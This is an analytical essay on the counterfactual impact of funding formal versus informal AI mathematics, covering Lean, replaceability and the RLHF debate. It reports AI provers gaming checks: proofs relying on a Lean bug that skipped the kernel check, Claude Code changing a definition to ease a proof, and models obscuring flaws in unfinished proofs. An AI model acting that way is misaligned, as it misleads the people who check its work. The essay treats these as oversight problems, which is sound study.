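# The counterfactual impact of funding formal versus informal AI mathematics

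## Formal and informal mathematics by AI

AI systems write mathematical proofs in two forms. Informal mathematics uses the ordinary mathematical prose and symbols found in journals and textbooks, and people or other AI models judge whether the proofs are correct. Formal mathematics uses a language so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. The frontier laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have funded their own work on informal mathematics, while donations have largely funded the shared tools of formal mathematics.

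Some people conclude from this division that a donor who cares about AI safety can fund the formal side to improve how we check AI output, without making AI systems much more capable. Judging that conclusion requires some understanding of what a formal proof is and how much assurance a computer check of it provides. A very small theorem can illustrate both.

### One theorem, two proofs

The sum of two even numbers is even. An annotated exercise for students, *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, has a prose proof that goes roughly like this:

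> Let *a* and *b* be even integers. By the definition of "even", there are integers *m* and *n* with *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*. By algebra, *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). Since *m* + *n* is an integer, *a* + *b* is even.

Here is the theorem again in Lean, the programming language and proof assistant used for most current formal mathematics by AI. The code follows the chapter *Quantifiers and Equality* in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, with some names changed.

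```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines *a* to be even if there is some *k* with *a* = 2*k*. The line beginning with "theorem" states that, given evidence that *a* is even (ha) and that *b* is even (hb), *a* + *b* is even. The last two lines are the proof. They unpack the evidence into *m* and *n*, give *m* + *n* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*, and justify the equation by rewriting with *a* = 2*m*, *b* = 2*n*, and the distributive law, which is called Nat.mul_add in Lean's library. The prose proof covers that last step with "by algebra", which readers accept. Deleting Nat.mul_add from the Lean version makes the checker report an error, because 2*m* + 2*n* and 2(*m* + *n*) are different expressions and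 the proof no longer gives a reason why they are equal.

The two theorems differ slightly. The prose theorem covers integers, including negative ones, while the Lean theorem covers only Nat, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it proves nothing about −4 + 6. The difference is harmless here, but Lean gives no warning of it.

### What the kernel checks

Commands such as rw (for "rewrite") rely on a lot of hidden code, and users can program new ones. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that Lean translates every proof, whatever tool produced it, into a minimal language. A small separate program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the translation. A faulty command may fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof the command produces.

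When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows, by the rules of Lean's logic, from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file contains or imports. Lean's developers caution in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* that the editor will still mark a theorem as successful if an earlier theorem it relies on uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals these gaps.

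The developers also distinguish honest authors from malicious ones, and put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Past bugs give some reason for this caution. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. The kernel itself has also had a bug relevant to its soundness, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

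For high-risk cases, the developers recommend a stricter routine. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, a tool builds the proof in an isolated environment, and the official kernel and an independently written checker can each check it. A false proof would have to exploit a bug in both to pass. This resolves most doubts about the proof, but not about whether the statement is the intended one.

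### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement means what its author intended, and they get it wrong fairly often.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. The claim that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, where 2 − 3 + 3 = 3, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. Other errors come from the translation. In CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem whose assumptions no object could satisfy, so any conclusion could be proved from them. Their automatic checks of five such test sets and their variants, about 10,000 problems, produced 4,833 warnings. Only 398 of these came with a mechanical demonstration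 of an error, and the variants overlap, so the 4,833 warnings do not give an error rate.

Specialists make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote formal statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers in that leading journal. The work took ten months, and people with Lean experience reviewed every statement in depth. The team then had AI models audit the files, which exposed mistakes the reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In 7 other cases, the audit found assumptions, mostly trivial, that the published papers had left out.

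*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a translation can be provably equivalent to a trusted version without meaning the same thing. "Five is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because the library proves both, so each trivially implies the other. A stronger prover finds more of these empty equivalences. The paper instead proposes accepting a pair only if a chain of permitted rewritings leads from each statement to the other. With a language model writing the proofs, this test accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, at best, 330 of 407 equivalent ones. But it requires a trusted formal version, which somebody still has to write and read for each new theorem.

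In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The proof passes Lean's checks, but mathematicians are arguing about whether it answers the original question, according to *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Superinteressante's interview with Lean's creator.

### Lean, Mathlib and autoformalization

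Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, released it in 2013 while at Microsoft, where researchers used such tools to show that software had no bugs. In 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO ("focused research organization"), the non-profit that now develops Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Other proof assistants include Rocq and Isabelle. Mathematicians are drawn to Lean largely because of Mathlib, a community-maintained library of definitions and theorems that they can build on. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Only 28 maintainers can accept contributions.

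Mathlib's definitions limit which theorems anyone can conveniently state in Lean. Before choosing their 50 papers, Browning and colleagues sorted all 207 that the journal had published since 2020 by how hard the main theorem would be to express in Lean. They judged that 40 needed only Mathlib's existing definitions, while 30 needed definitions that would be a major research project to write. They found that theorems in whole fields, such as symplectic geometry and Lie theory, were often "essentially impossible to even state right now". Writing the missing definitions is slow, and anyone, including companies, can use them for free.

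Autoformalization is machine translation of informal statements or proofs into formal ones. It used to be a specialist's research topic, but Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, now gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model verify their own papers. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that code can compile and still fail to capture the intended meaning, because a theorem's meaning depends partly on surrounding definitions and unwritten conventions. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) discusses a milder kind of unfaithfulness, in which a formal proof establishes the right statement by a route quite unlike the original argument. The theorem is still verified, but a reader learns less from the proof.

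### How a language model produces each kind

To get an informal proof, a person poses a problem and the model writes an argument in ordinary prose, which is checked afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question in optimization theory that had been open for 42 years. The model kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He fed the correct parts back with a new prompt, and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. The pace of the work was limited by how fast he could check proofs, and people miss errors when they are tired.

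In formal mathematics, the model writes a proof as Lean code and a program checks it. The same check can also train the model. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the Lean FRO's board, describes in the magazine Asterisk how Google DeepMind built AlphaProof this way. There were too few Lean proofs to learn from, so the developers used a version of their Gemini model to translate informal mathematics into Lean. AlphaProof then attempted proofs, and Lean checked which were valid. When a target problem was too hard, the system generated easier variants, trained on those, and progressed to harder ones. A training signal that comes from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Because it needs no human grader, a company can apply it millions of times. Marblestone points out that a mistranslated problem does little harm during training, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is still an example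 of valid reasoning.

In practice, AI mathematics often mixes formal and informal work. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models in October 2026, about 45% came with some Lean code, according to a Xena post. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Three cases are too few to show that papers with Lean code are more reliable, and according to the same post, much of the code had not yet gone through the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs.

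### The donor's hope and the donor's worry

Formal proofs could let a person check a short statement instead of a long argument, and the same tools could verify software. One concern is that an AI system that reasons better about mathematics may simply be more capable in general.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is hopeful about formal proof and uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Hardly anyone can audit the proof, but the statement is short, and if the proof is in Lean, a person only has to read the statement and its definitions. The longer the proof, the more reading this saves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more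 than anyone could read, and that the Lean FRO declared "full confidence" in it after running the checker. Miranda concedes that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all".

The more practical hope is to verify software. Amazon Web Services already uses Lean to prove safety properties of Cedar, the system that controls who may access what in its cloud. Such work has been rare because it was expensive. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, which made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography. If AI lowers that cost, people could demand proofs about code that AI systems write. They would still have to specify correctly what the code should do, and for a large program that specification may be much longer than the statement of Fermat's theorem.

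Companies invest in AI mathematics partly because they expect it to improve general AI. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Harmonic, a company that builds AI provers, raised money on the argument that mathematical training will help models reason in other domains. Marblestone called whether such training transfers an open question, though he wrote before most of the results of 2025 and 2026. If it transfers strongly, a donor who improves what provers train on also improves general AI systems, whatever the grant was for.

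Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Replaceability is the share of a grant's results that others would have produced anyway in the relevant period. Capability externality is the increase in general AI capability that a grant causes as a side effect. Suppose a foundation pays to add symplectic geometry to Mathlib, and a company would have written the same definitions within the year anyway. The grant does little good or harm if the company would have published them, but if the company would have kept them private, the grant lets people outside the company use them.

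Does paying for the formal side add little capability, then, and does the answer hold once the laboratories write formal proofs themselves?

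## How to estimate what a grant changes

No one can observe what would have happened without a grant, so estimating its counterfactual impact requires guessing what other donors, volunteers and companies would have done. People have debated how to make such guesses for years, often when choosing careers and charities, and much of what they worked out also applies to grants for mathematics.

### Replaceability

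*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on socially useful careers, illustrates the basic idea with a surgeon. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because somebody else would probably have taken the job.

The post's main purpose was to stop people from misusing this idea. Some had used it to excuse harmful jobs, and others to dismiss jobs at good charities, on the grounds that someone else would do the same harm or good anyway. 80,000 Hours rejected both conclusions, because even if your true impact is half of what it appears to be, half of a large benefit or harm is still large. It also apologized for having sometimes presented the idea in a misleadingly simple way.

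The size of the discount is also hard to know. An employer that loses its first choice may leave the post empty or hire someone much worse. And if you take the job, the person who would have taken it does something else, which has its own effects. 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A funder can similarly ask recipients what they would do without the money, and ask companies what they intend to write anyway. Neither answer is very reliable, since recipients have a reason to play down their other options and companies have reasons to keep their plans private.

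### One discount for benefit and harm alike

A little algebra shows what replaceability can do for a donor's argument. Say a grant pays for an amount *p* of progress in formal mathematics. Each unit of progress brings a safety benefit *s* and a gain *c* in general AI capability. Each unit of capability does an amount of harm *λ* (lambda), measured on the same scale as the benefit. Let *r* be the replaceability of the grant's results, a number between 0 and 1. Then:

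> net effect = *p* × (1 − *r*) × (*s* − *λc*)

Since 1 − *r* is never negative, replaceability can shrink the effect, to zero if *r* is 1, but it can't turn a harmful grant into a good one. The sign of the effect depends only on whether *s* is larger than *λc*.

In an example with invented numbers, *p* and *s* are both 1. If *λc* is 0.5, the net effect is 0.4 when *r* is 0.2 and 0.05 when *r* is 0.9. If *λc* is 1.5, the net effects for the same values of *r* are −0.4 and −0.05.

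A field is neglected when *r* is low, so a grant to it changes more, for better and for worse, than a grant to a crowded field. We therefore can't conclude from the lack of funders alone that formal mathematics has a small capability externality. If there is an externality, the donor is responsible for more of it because the field is neglected.

People are often inconsistent about *r*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject, reproduces the passage. When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, researchers object that cuts are futile because someone else will do the work. Almost nobody objects to a funding increase on the same grounds, although the argument applies equally well.

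### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom argued that funding cuts are not futile even if people eventually build every feasible technology, because it still matters when they build it, who builds it and in what circumstances.

Bostrom had drawn a practical conclusion from this twelve years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He granted that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but argued that people could still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He recommended "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccine research should move ahead while work on biological weapons is delayed as long as possible.

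In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommended the idea to governments, companies and philanthropic funders of research. They model it on climate policy, in which societies advance low-emission technologies to limit the damage from others. They say the approach requires anticipating what a technology will do and changing how soon it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same proposal under a new name.

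Formal mathematics fits this scheme awkwardly because the scheme works best when some technologies raise risk and others lower it, and a single Lean library might do both. It might help people check what AI systems produce and also give companies something to train on. Bostrom would call a development neutral if it helped attack and defense equally, unless responsible countries were making it. But one of a grant's two effects may be more replaceable than the other, and a donor can build a valid argument on that difference.

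### Separate discounts

Let *r_s* be the share of the safety benefit that would arrive anyway, and *r_c* the share of the capability gain that would arrive anyway. For each unit of progress:

> net effect = (1 − *r_s*) × *s* − *λ* × (1 − *r_c*) × *c*

If *r_s* and *r_c* are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula. If they differ, replaceability can change the sign. A donor who wants to show that formal work is safe to fund has to argue separately that the capability would arrive anyway (*r_c* is high) and that the benefits would not (*r_s* is low).

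The capability and the benefit that come from one library can have different replaceabilities, *r_c* and *r_s*. If somebody else would have written and published the same library, both would have arrived anyway. The two can differ when companies have other ways of getting the capability. Perhaps they could get the same improvement in reasoning by training on programming problems or on prose mathematics, while a trustworthy way to check a proof has no such substitute. They can also differ if a company would have written the definitions but kept them private, in which case *r_c* is high and *r_s* is low.

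High spending by companies does not establish that *r_c* is high. If companies spend a thousand times as much as the donor, the donor's contribution to capability is probably a tiny part of the total, but it still adds to the total unless it duplicates something the companies would have had anyway. The donor also has to compare that contribution with the grant's benefit, which is probably tiny by the same standard.

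People disagree about *λ* as well. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it would help with other risks. For someone who agrees, *λ* is negative and a capability gain counts in the grant's favor. At the other extreme, some people think "it would have happened anyway" is no excuse. 80,000 Hours notes that, on most non-consequentialist moral theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is just about to. A donor who thinks about AI capability this way should set *r_c* to zero, whatever the companies are doing.

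Self-deception is also a risk. Bostrom describes someone who reasons that a harmful technology is coming regardless, so they might as well collect the benefits of inventing it. He imagines them saying of a device that will soon destroy the world, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" The reasoning is valid if the harm really is coming regardless, but a person who wants the grant is badly placed to judge whether it is.

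### Three invented cases

The numbers in this table are made up to show how the formula behaves. None of them is an estimate.

| Case | *s* | *λc* | *r_s* | *r_c* | Benefit added | Harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories leave formal proving to donors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Laboratories enter formal proving | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
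| Formal work supplies scarce capability | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

As long as the laboratories leave formal proving to donors, most of the benefit depends on the grant, but very little of the capability does. Hopeful donors have this situation in mind.

Once the laboratories write formal proofs themselves, the harm from the grant halves, but the benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the laboratories now produce most of that too. The net effect drops by more than three quarters, to 0.175. Laboratory entry can therefore reduce the harm and the benefit together, so a grant that adds little to AI capability may also do little good. A net effect of 0.175 may still be worth having, but the donor should compare it with what the same money could do elsewhere.

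If formal work supplies capability that the laboratories can't easily get another way, neglect makes things worse. The grant adds as much benefit as it did when the laboratories stayed out, but it adds more harm than benefit.

The formula also gives the donor's margin for error. With *s* = 1, the grant breaks even when *λc* equals (1 − *r_s*) / (1 − *r_c*), which is 8 if the laboratories stay out. The assumed value was 0.5, so the donor could underestimate the harm by a factor of sixteen before the grant stopped doing good. Almost all of this margin comes from the assumption that 90% of the capability would arrive anyway. If *r_c* were 0.2, the break-even value would be 1. A donor who is unsure how harmful capability is should therefore put a lot of effort into estimating *r_c*.

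### The argument over RLHF

AI safety researchers have already had this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards getting AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends the work against the charge that it did more for capability than for safety.

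He thinks *c* was small, because RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time and training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expects safety research in general to contribute little to capability, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. He thinks *r_c* was high, because the more RLHF came to matter, the more certain it was that companies would do it anyway. He thinks *s* was substantial, because it is hard to work productively on the more difficult problems before a basic method is running. He also gives a reason to think *λ* is lower than it looks. If safety researchers hold back a useful technique, people underestimate AI for longer, and progress then comes faster and more abruptly. His estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years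 and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

Readers disputed most of this in the comments. One estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. This reader doubted that others would have done the work, since the only other capability-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that somebody would have done it later, when it mattered.

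This reader also accused the researchers of inconsistency for arguing at the time that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, then saying afterwards that the harm would have happened anyway. That is a fair objection to anyone using a single *r*, but Christiano's position makes more sense with two. The benefit came from starting early on the next problem, when few others were interested, while the commercial value came later, when companies had every reason to do the work themselves. A donor to formal mathematics would need a similar explanation.

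In another exchange, a critic argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF was neutral if companies would have developed it anyway, and harmful if not. But the work is neutral only if *r* is exactly 1, and it is harmful only if *λc* exceeds *s*, which the critic hadn't shown. Someone replied in the thread that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that one has to compare any harm with the good.

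The discussion also gives donors a reason to be careful when they argue from neglect. The reader who made the $10 billion estimate recalled, while allowing that the memory might be wrong, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF would have such a large commercial effect, partly because more people interested in capability would then have been working on it. Companies' neglect of formal mathematics is likewise some evidence that *c* is low, since they want capable models and a field they ignore probably has little to offer them, but companies miss things. The same reasoning also counts against the donor once companies enter the field, because their arrival suggests that both *r_c* and *c* are higher than before.

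Even with ChatGPT on the market, the participants could not agree on how much RLHF had contributed. Comparisons between two similar OpenAI models, only one of which had gone through RLHF, had shown real but modest differences. The reader behind the $10 billion estimate cited Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot apparently built without RLHF, as a product that wasn't economically viable. By the end, one side guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while the other thought it was roughly eight to sixteen weeks. A donor estimating *c* for a library of definitions has much less evidence than the participants had about ChatGPT, which an analyst credited with 100 million monthly users.

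### Results that come sooner

Most grants bring forward something that would have existed eventually. For these grants, *r* depends on how far ahead the donor looks. Suppose a company would write and publish the same definitions two years later. Over the next ten years, the grant gives people two extra years with the definitions, and they would have had them for the other eight anyway, so *r* is 0.8. If the donor looks only two years ahead, *r* is 0. In general, if a grant brings a result forward by *T* years and the donor cares about the next *H* years, *r* is 1 − *T*/*H*.

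This treats every year as equally valuable, which is doubtful for safety tools. If people need a way to check AI-written software before a particular generation of AI systems comes into use, having it one year beforehand may be worth far more than having it for ten years afterwards. A donor who believes this should look at a short period around that date, and may find that *r_s* is much lower than it seemed.

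Speeding everything up equally does less good. *Differential technological development* quotes Christiano's argument about progress in general, which is that if you could replace the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people would enjoy the nineteenth century a lot more, but in the long run all the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. Likewise, a grant that brought forward both AI capability and the means of checking it by six months would leave them in the same order. It would help only if it brought the means of checking forward by more, or if having both sooner were good in itself.

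### Other people's money

A grant can also change where other people's money goes. It crowds in money if others give because the donor did, and crowds out money if others hold back for the same reason. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) works through both effects with figures from global health, where people call them leveraging and funging.

In the crowding-in example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. If Gates would otherwise have spent that money on something half as valuable, the Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million of bednets. This is its own $1 million plus Gates's $400,000, minus the $200,000 worth of good that Gates gave up. If Gates would have spent the money on something better than bednets, attracting that money would have reduced the Against Malaria Foundation's impact.

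In the crowding-out example, the British aid department would have put in $500,000 if the charity had put in nothing. The department now spends that money on something half as valuable, so the charity's $1 million has a counterfactual impact of $750,000. If the department had found something equally good to fund, the charity's impact would have been the full $1 million.

So the donor needs to know who would have paid and what they will do with the money instead, neither of which appears in the formula. For formal mathematics, it matters a lot whether the displaced money belongs to a foundation or a company. A foundation that no longer has to pay for Lean's upkeep might support some other safety project, while a company might spend the savings on training a bigger model. The formula also leaves out a similar problem with crowding in. A grant that persuades a laboratory to take an interest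 in formal proof may bring in far more money than the donor gave, but the laboratory would spend it with its own aims in mind.

The formula also assumes that money buys progress in smooth amounts. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticize methods of comparing charities for what they call marginalism, a presupposition about the size of benefits that they consider false in many contexts. Formal libraries may be one of those contexts, because a theorem can't be stated until all the definitions it needs are in place. If several donors pay for the definitions together, one donor's share may decide whether the project succeeds, or may make no difference.

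### Sharing the credit

When several parties contribute to a result, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to the total. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Without either one, the other would still have invented it, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero, even though calculus is valuable. Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units of the joint project, since the project needs both contributions. If both maximize their own counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced separately.

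Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from cooperative game theory. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining, and the shares always add up to the total. Newton adds all of calculus if he joins before Leibniz and nothing if he joins after, so he gets half. Alice and Bob each get 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for the separate ones, so they now correctly choose the separate ones.

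Harm works the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available, and he assumes that the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage. Donors and laboratories could end up in the same position with formal mathematics, each setting *r_c* close to 1 because of the others.

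The Shapley value depends on how one counts the participants, so *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes too far in calling it "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates three million people, and a small charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten organizations, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. A donor to Lean would have to decide whether to count Mathlib's 770 contributors as one participant or as 770.

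For a donor deciding whether to make a particular grant, the counterfactual is still the right comparison because it measures the difference the grant makes. Alice and Bob could have solved their problem by talking to each other and comparing what their combined $2,000 could do. The Shapley value is more useful for checking reasoning that many donors might follow at once. If every funder of formal mathematics argues that the others make its own capability externality negligible, they should estimate the combined effect of their grants.

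### People who change jobs

Grants also pay for training people, who may later work for someone else. Looking back on his time at OpenAI, Christiano wrote that the strongest argument for a negative impact came from safety-minded people helping to train language models, not from RLHF itself. Some members of his team later applied their results in OpenAI's products.

The same could happen with Lean. A grant might pay a young mathematician to spend three years learning to write formal definitions, after which a laboratory hires them to build a prover. How much this adds to capability depends on whom the laboratory would have hired otherwise. It adds little if there are plenty of qualified people. But Mathlib has only 28 maintainers, and when experts are that scarce, the laboratory might not have found anyone as good without the grant. Mathlib may also be unable to replace the person it loses,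 so the scarcity that increases the grant's effect on capability could also reduce its benefit.

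## The case that formal funding adds little to AI capability

People who ask donors to support formal mathematics usually describe its benefits and say little about its effect on AI capability. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument that such grants add little capability, so the version here is a reconstruction from claims that several people have made for their own purposes. It has five premises:

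1. The frontier laboratories will keep improving informal reasoning, whatever donors do.
2. General AI capability comes mainly from that work.
3. Formal tools have less money than they could use well.
4. Formal tools bring safety benefits that the laboratories would supply late or not at all.
5. Little of what a formal grant pays for makes general AI models more capable.

The conclusion is that an extra grant for formal work buys a lot of safety and little capability.

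The argument fails without the last premise, which is easy to leave unstated. The premise is needed because what matters is the grant's own effect, not the laboratories' share of progress in AI. A shortage of money for formal tools can't replace it, because a grant to a neglected field has a larger effect, whether good or bad.

### Who defends each premise

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, comes closest to asserting that the laboratories will make progress regardless of donations. The post predicted that competition would soon lead them to release models that could write "near-superhuman proofs in Lean". The premise requires only that the laboratories improve informal reasoning, but the post expected them to improve formal proof as well. A donor who agrees can't argue that companies are ignoring formal proof, but can argue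 that donations will make little difference to how good the companies' provers get.

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk partly supports the claim that general capability comes from informal reasoning. He wrote that OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering, did much better on a range of tasks. He added that it was unclear whether such models would also do better at formal proof, so the general gains came before any clear gain in formal work. But he also thought formal work could drive innovations in AI itself, and reported that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek were already working on autoformalization.

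Several people say that formal work needs money. Miranda writes that the Lean FRO is "fighting to stay funded" and asks readers to support it. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), counts about 30 papers on formal methods in AI in 2023, up from about 3 in 2018, while papers on large language models had passed 1,000 a year. These counts measure attention more than money, and they stop in 2023.

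In a note in the same document, the researcher known as davidad wrote that the major laboratories were focused on approaches to safety that "do not target any proof-like guarantees". This is the plainest statement that laboratories won't supply the benefits themselves.

No one clearly defends the premise that formal grants do little for general models. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, an early forum post, expresses the hope that automated proving would make problems about AI motivation easier to understand, but leaves open what limits to expect on the problems that superhuman mathematics could solve. The obvious objection to the premise is that companies can use Lean's proof-checking results to train their models. A donor can answer this objection only by looking at what a particular grant funds, and the promised benefits require funding quite different things.

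### Checkable answers from untrusted models

"Scalable oversight" refers to ways of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Miranda's argument for using formal proof for oversight began with colleagues' worry that models produce text faster than anyone can read it. One colleague had met students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain it or notice when it was wrong.

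Miranda replies that this treats checking as a single task, when the kernel can do most of it. The person still has to understand the statement and its definitions properly, so a careless reader gains little. When OpenAI reported in May 2026 that a model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, Miranda admitted not understanding the construction well enough to comment on it, and took this as a reason to want formal proofs. If even trained people can't follow the arguments, having more of them read the prose won't help much.

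Formal proof also helps if a model is trying to mislead its reader. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* said that almost all models of the time obscured or played down the flaws in proofs they couldn't finish, and predicted that this would get harder for people to detect as the models improved. The kernel rejects a formal proof with a missing step, however persuasive the prose around it. ARIA relies on the same property in a 2026 call for proposals on cybersecurity, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), which says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

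This gives the donor a reason to expect *s*, the safety benefit, to grow. If the laboratories will make models more capable whatever the donor funds, people will encounter more arguments they can't follow, and a way of checking those arguments will become more valuable.

How much of AI oversight can be formal depends on how much of it people can turn into theorems. Miranda's self-described "hot take" is that most of what we care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically. Many people will find this implausible, and they should expect formal oversight to work for mathematics and some software but not for judging, say, whether an AI system's advice about a merger is honest. Even in mathematics, models can change the problem they were given. A mathematician asking for a small grant on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code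 occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The applicant's remedy resembles the strict routine that Lean's developers recommend, in which a person writes the statement without AI help.

### Software that resists attack

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* was written after several philanthropic organizations asked how to spend money on formal methods. It predicts that freely available AI models will soon let an ordinary teenager with a few hundred dollars carry out attacks that only a nation-state could have managed in 2018. It recommends training formal-methods experts around the world and lending them to companies and cities to prove that important software lacks certain weaknesses. The author expects this to reduce the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking, and doesn't claim that it solves AI safety in general.

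An earlier project by the American military's research agency provides evidence that the method works. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed formal tools on a small quadcopter and specialists then applied them to an unmanned Boeing helicopter. She concludes that systems built this way could be "significantly more secure than current norms".

The cost that kept such work rare may be falling quickly. Inc. Russia reports that researchers used an AI tool to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, when a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. We can't infer from one protocol what it would cost to verify a hospital's records system, but if the figures are even roughly typical, a donor can now fund much more verification with the same money.

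Some of this work would protect AI systems themselves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that use strict partitions, one-way data links and formal methods to protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments, and says that people could build them with existing technology. Keystone, a project funded through ARIA's call, is writing software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees. The project might prove, for example, that two customers whose queries share a chip can't see each other's data. Guarding a model or separating its users doesn't make it reason better, so these projects fit the argument that formal funding adds little to AI capability.

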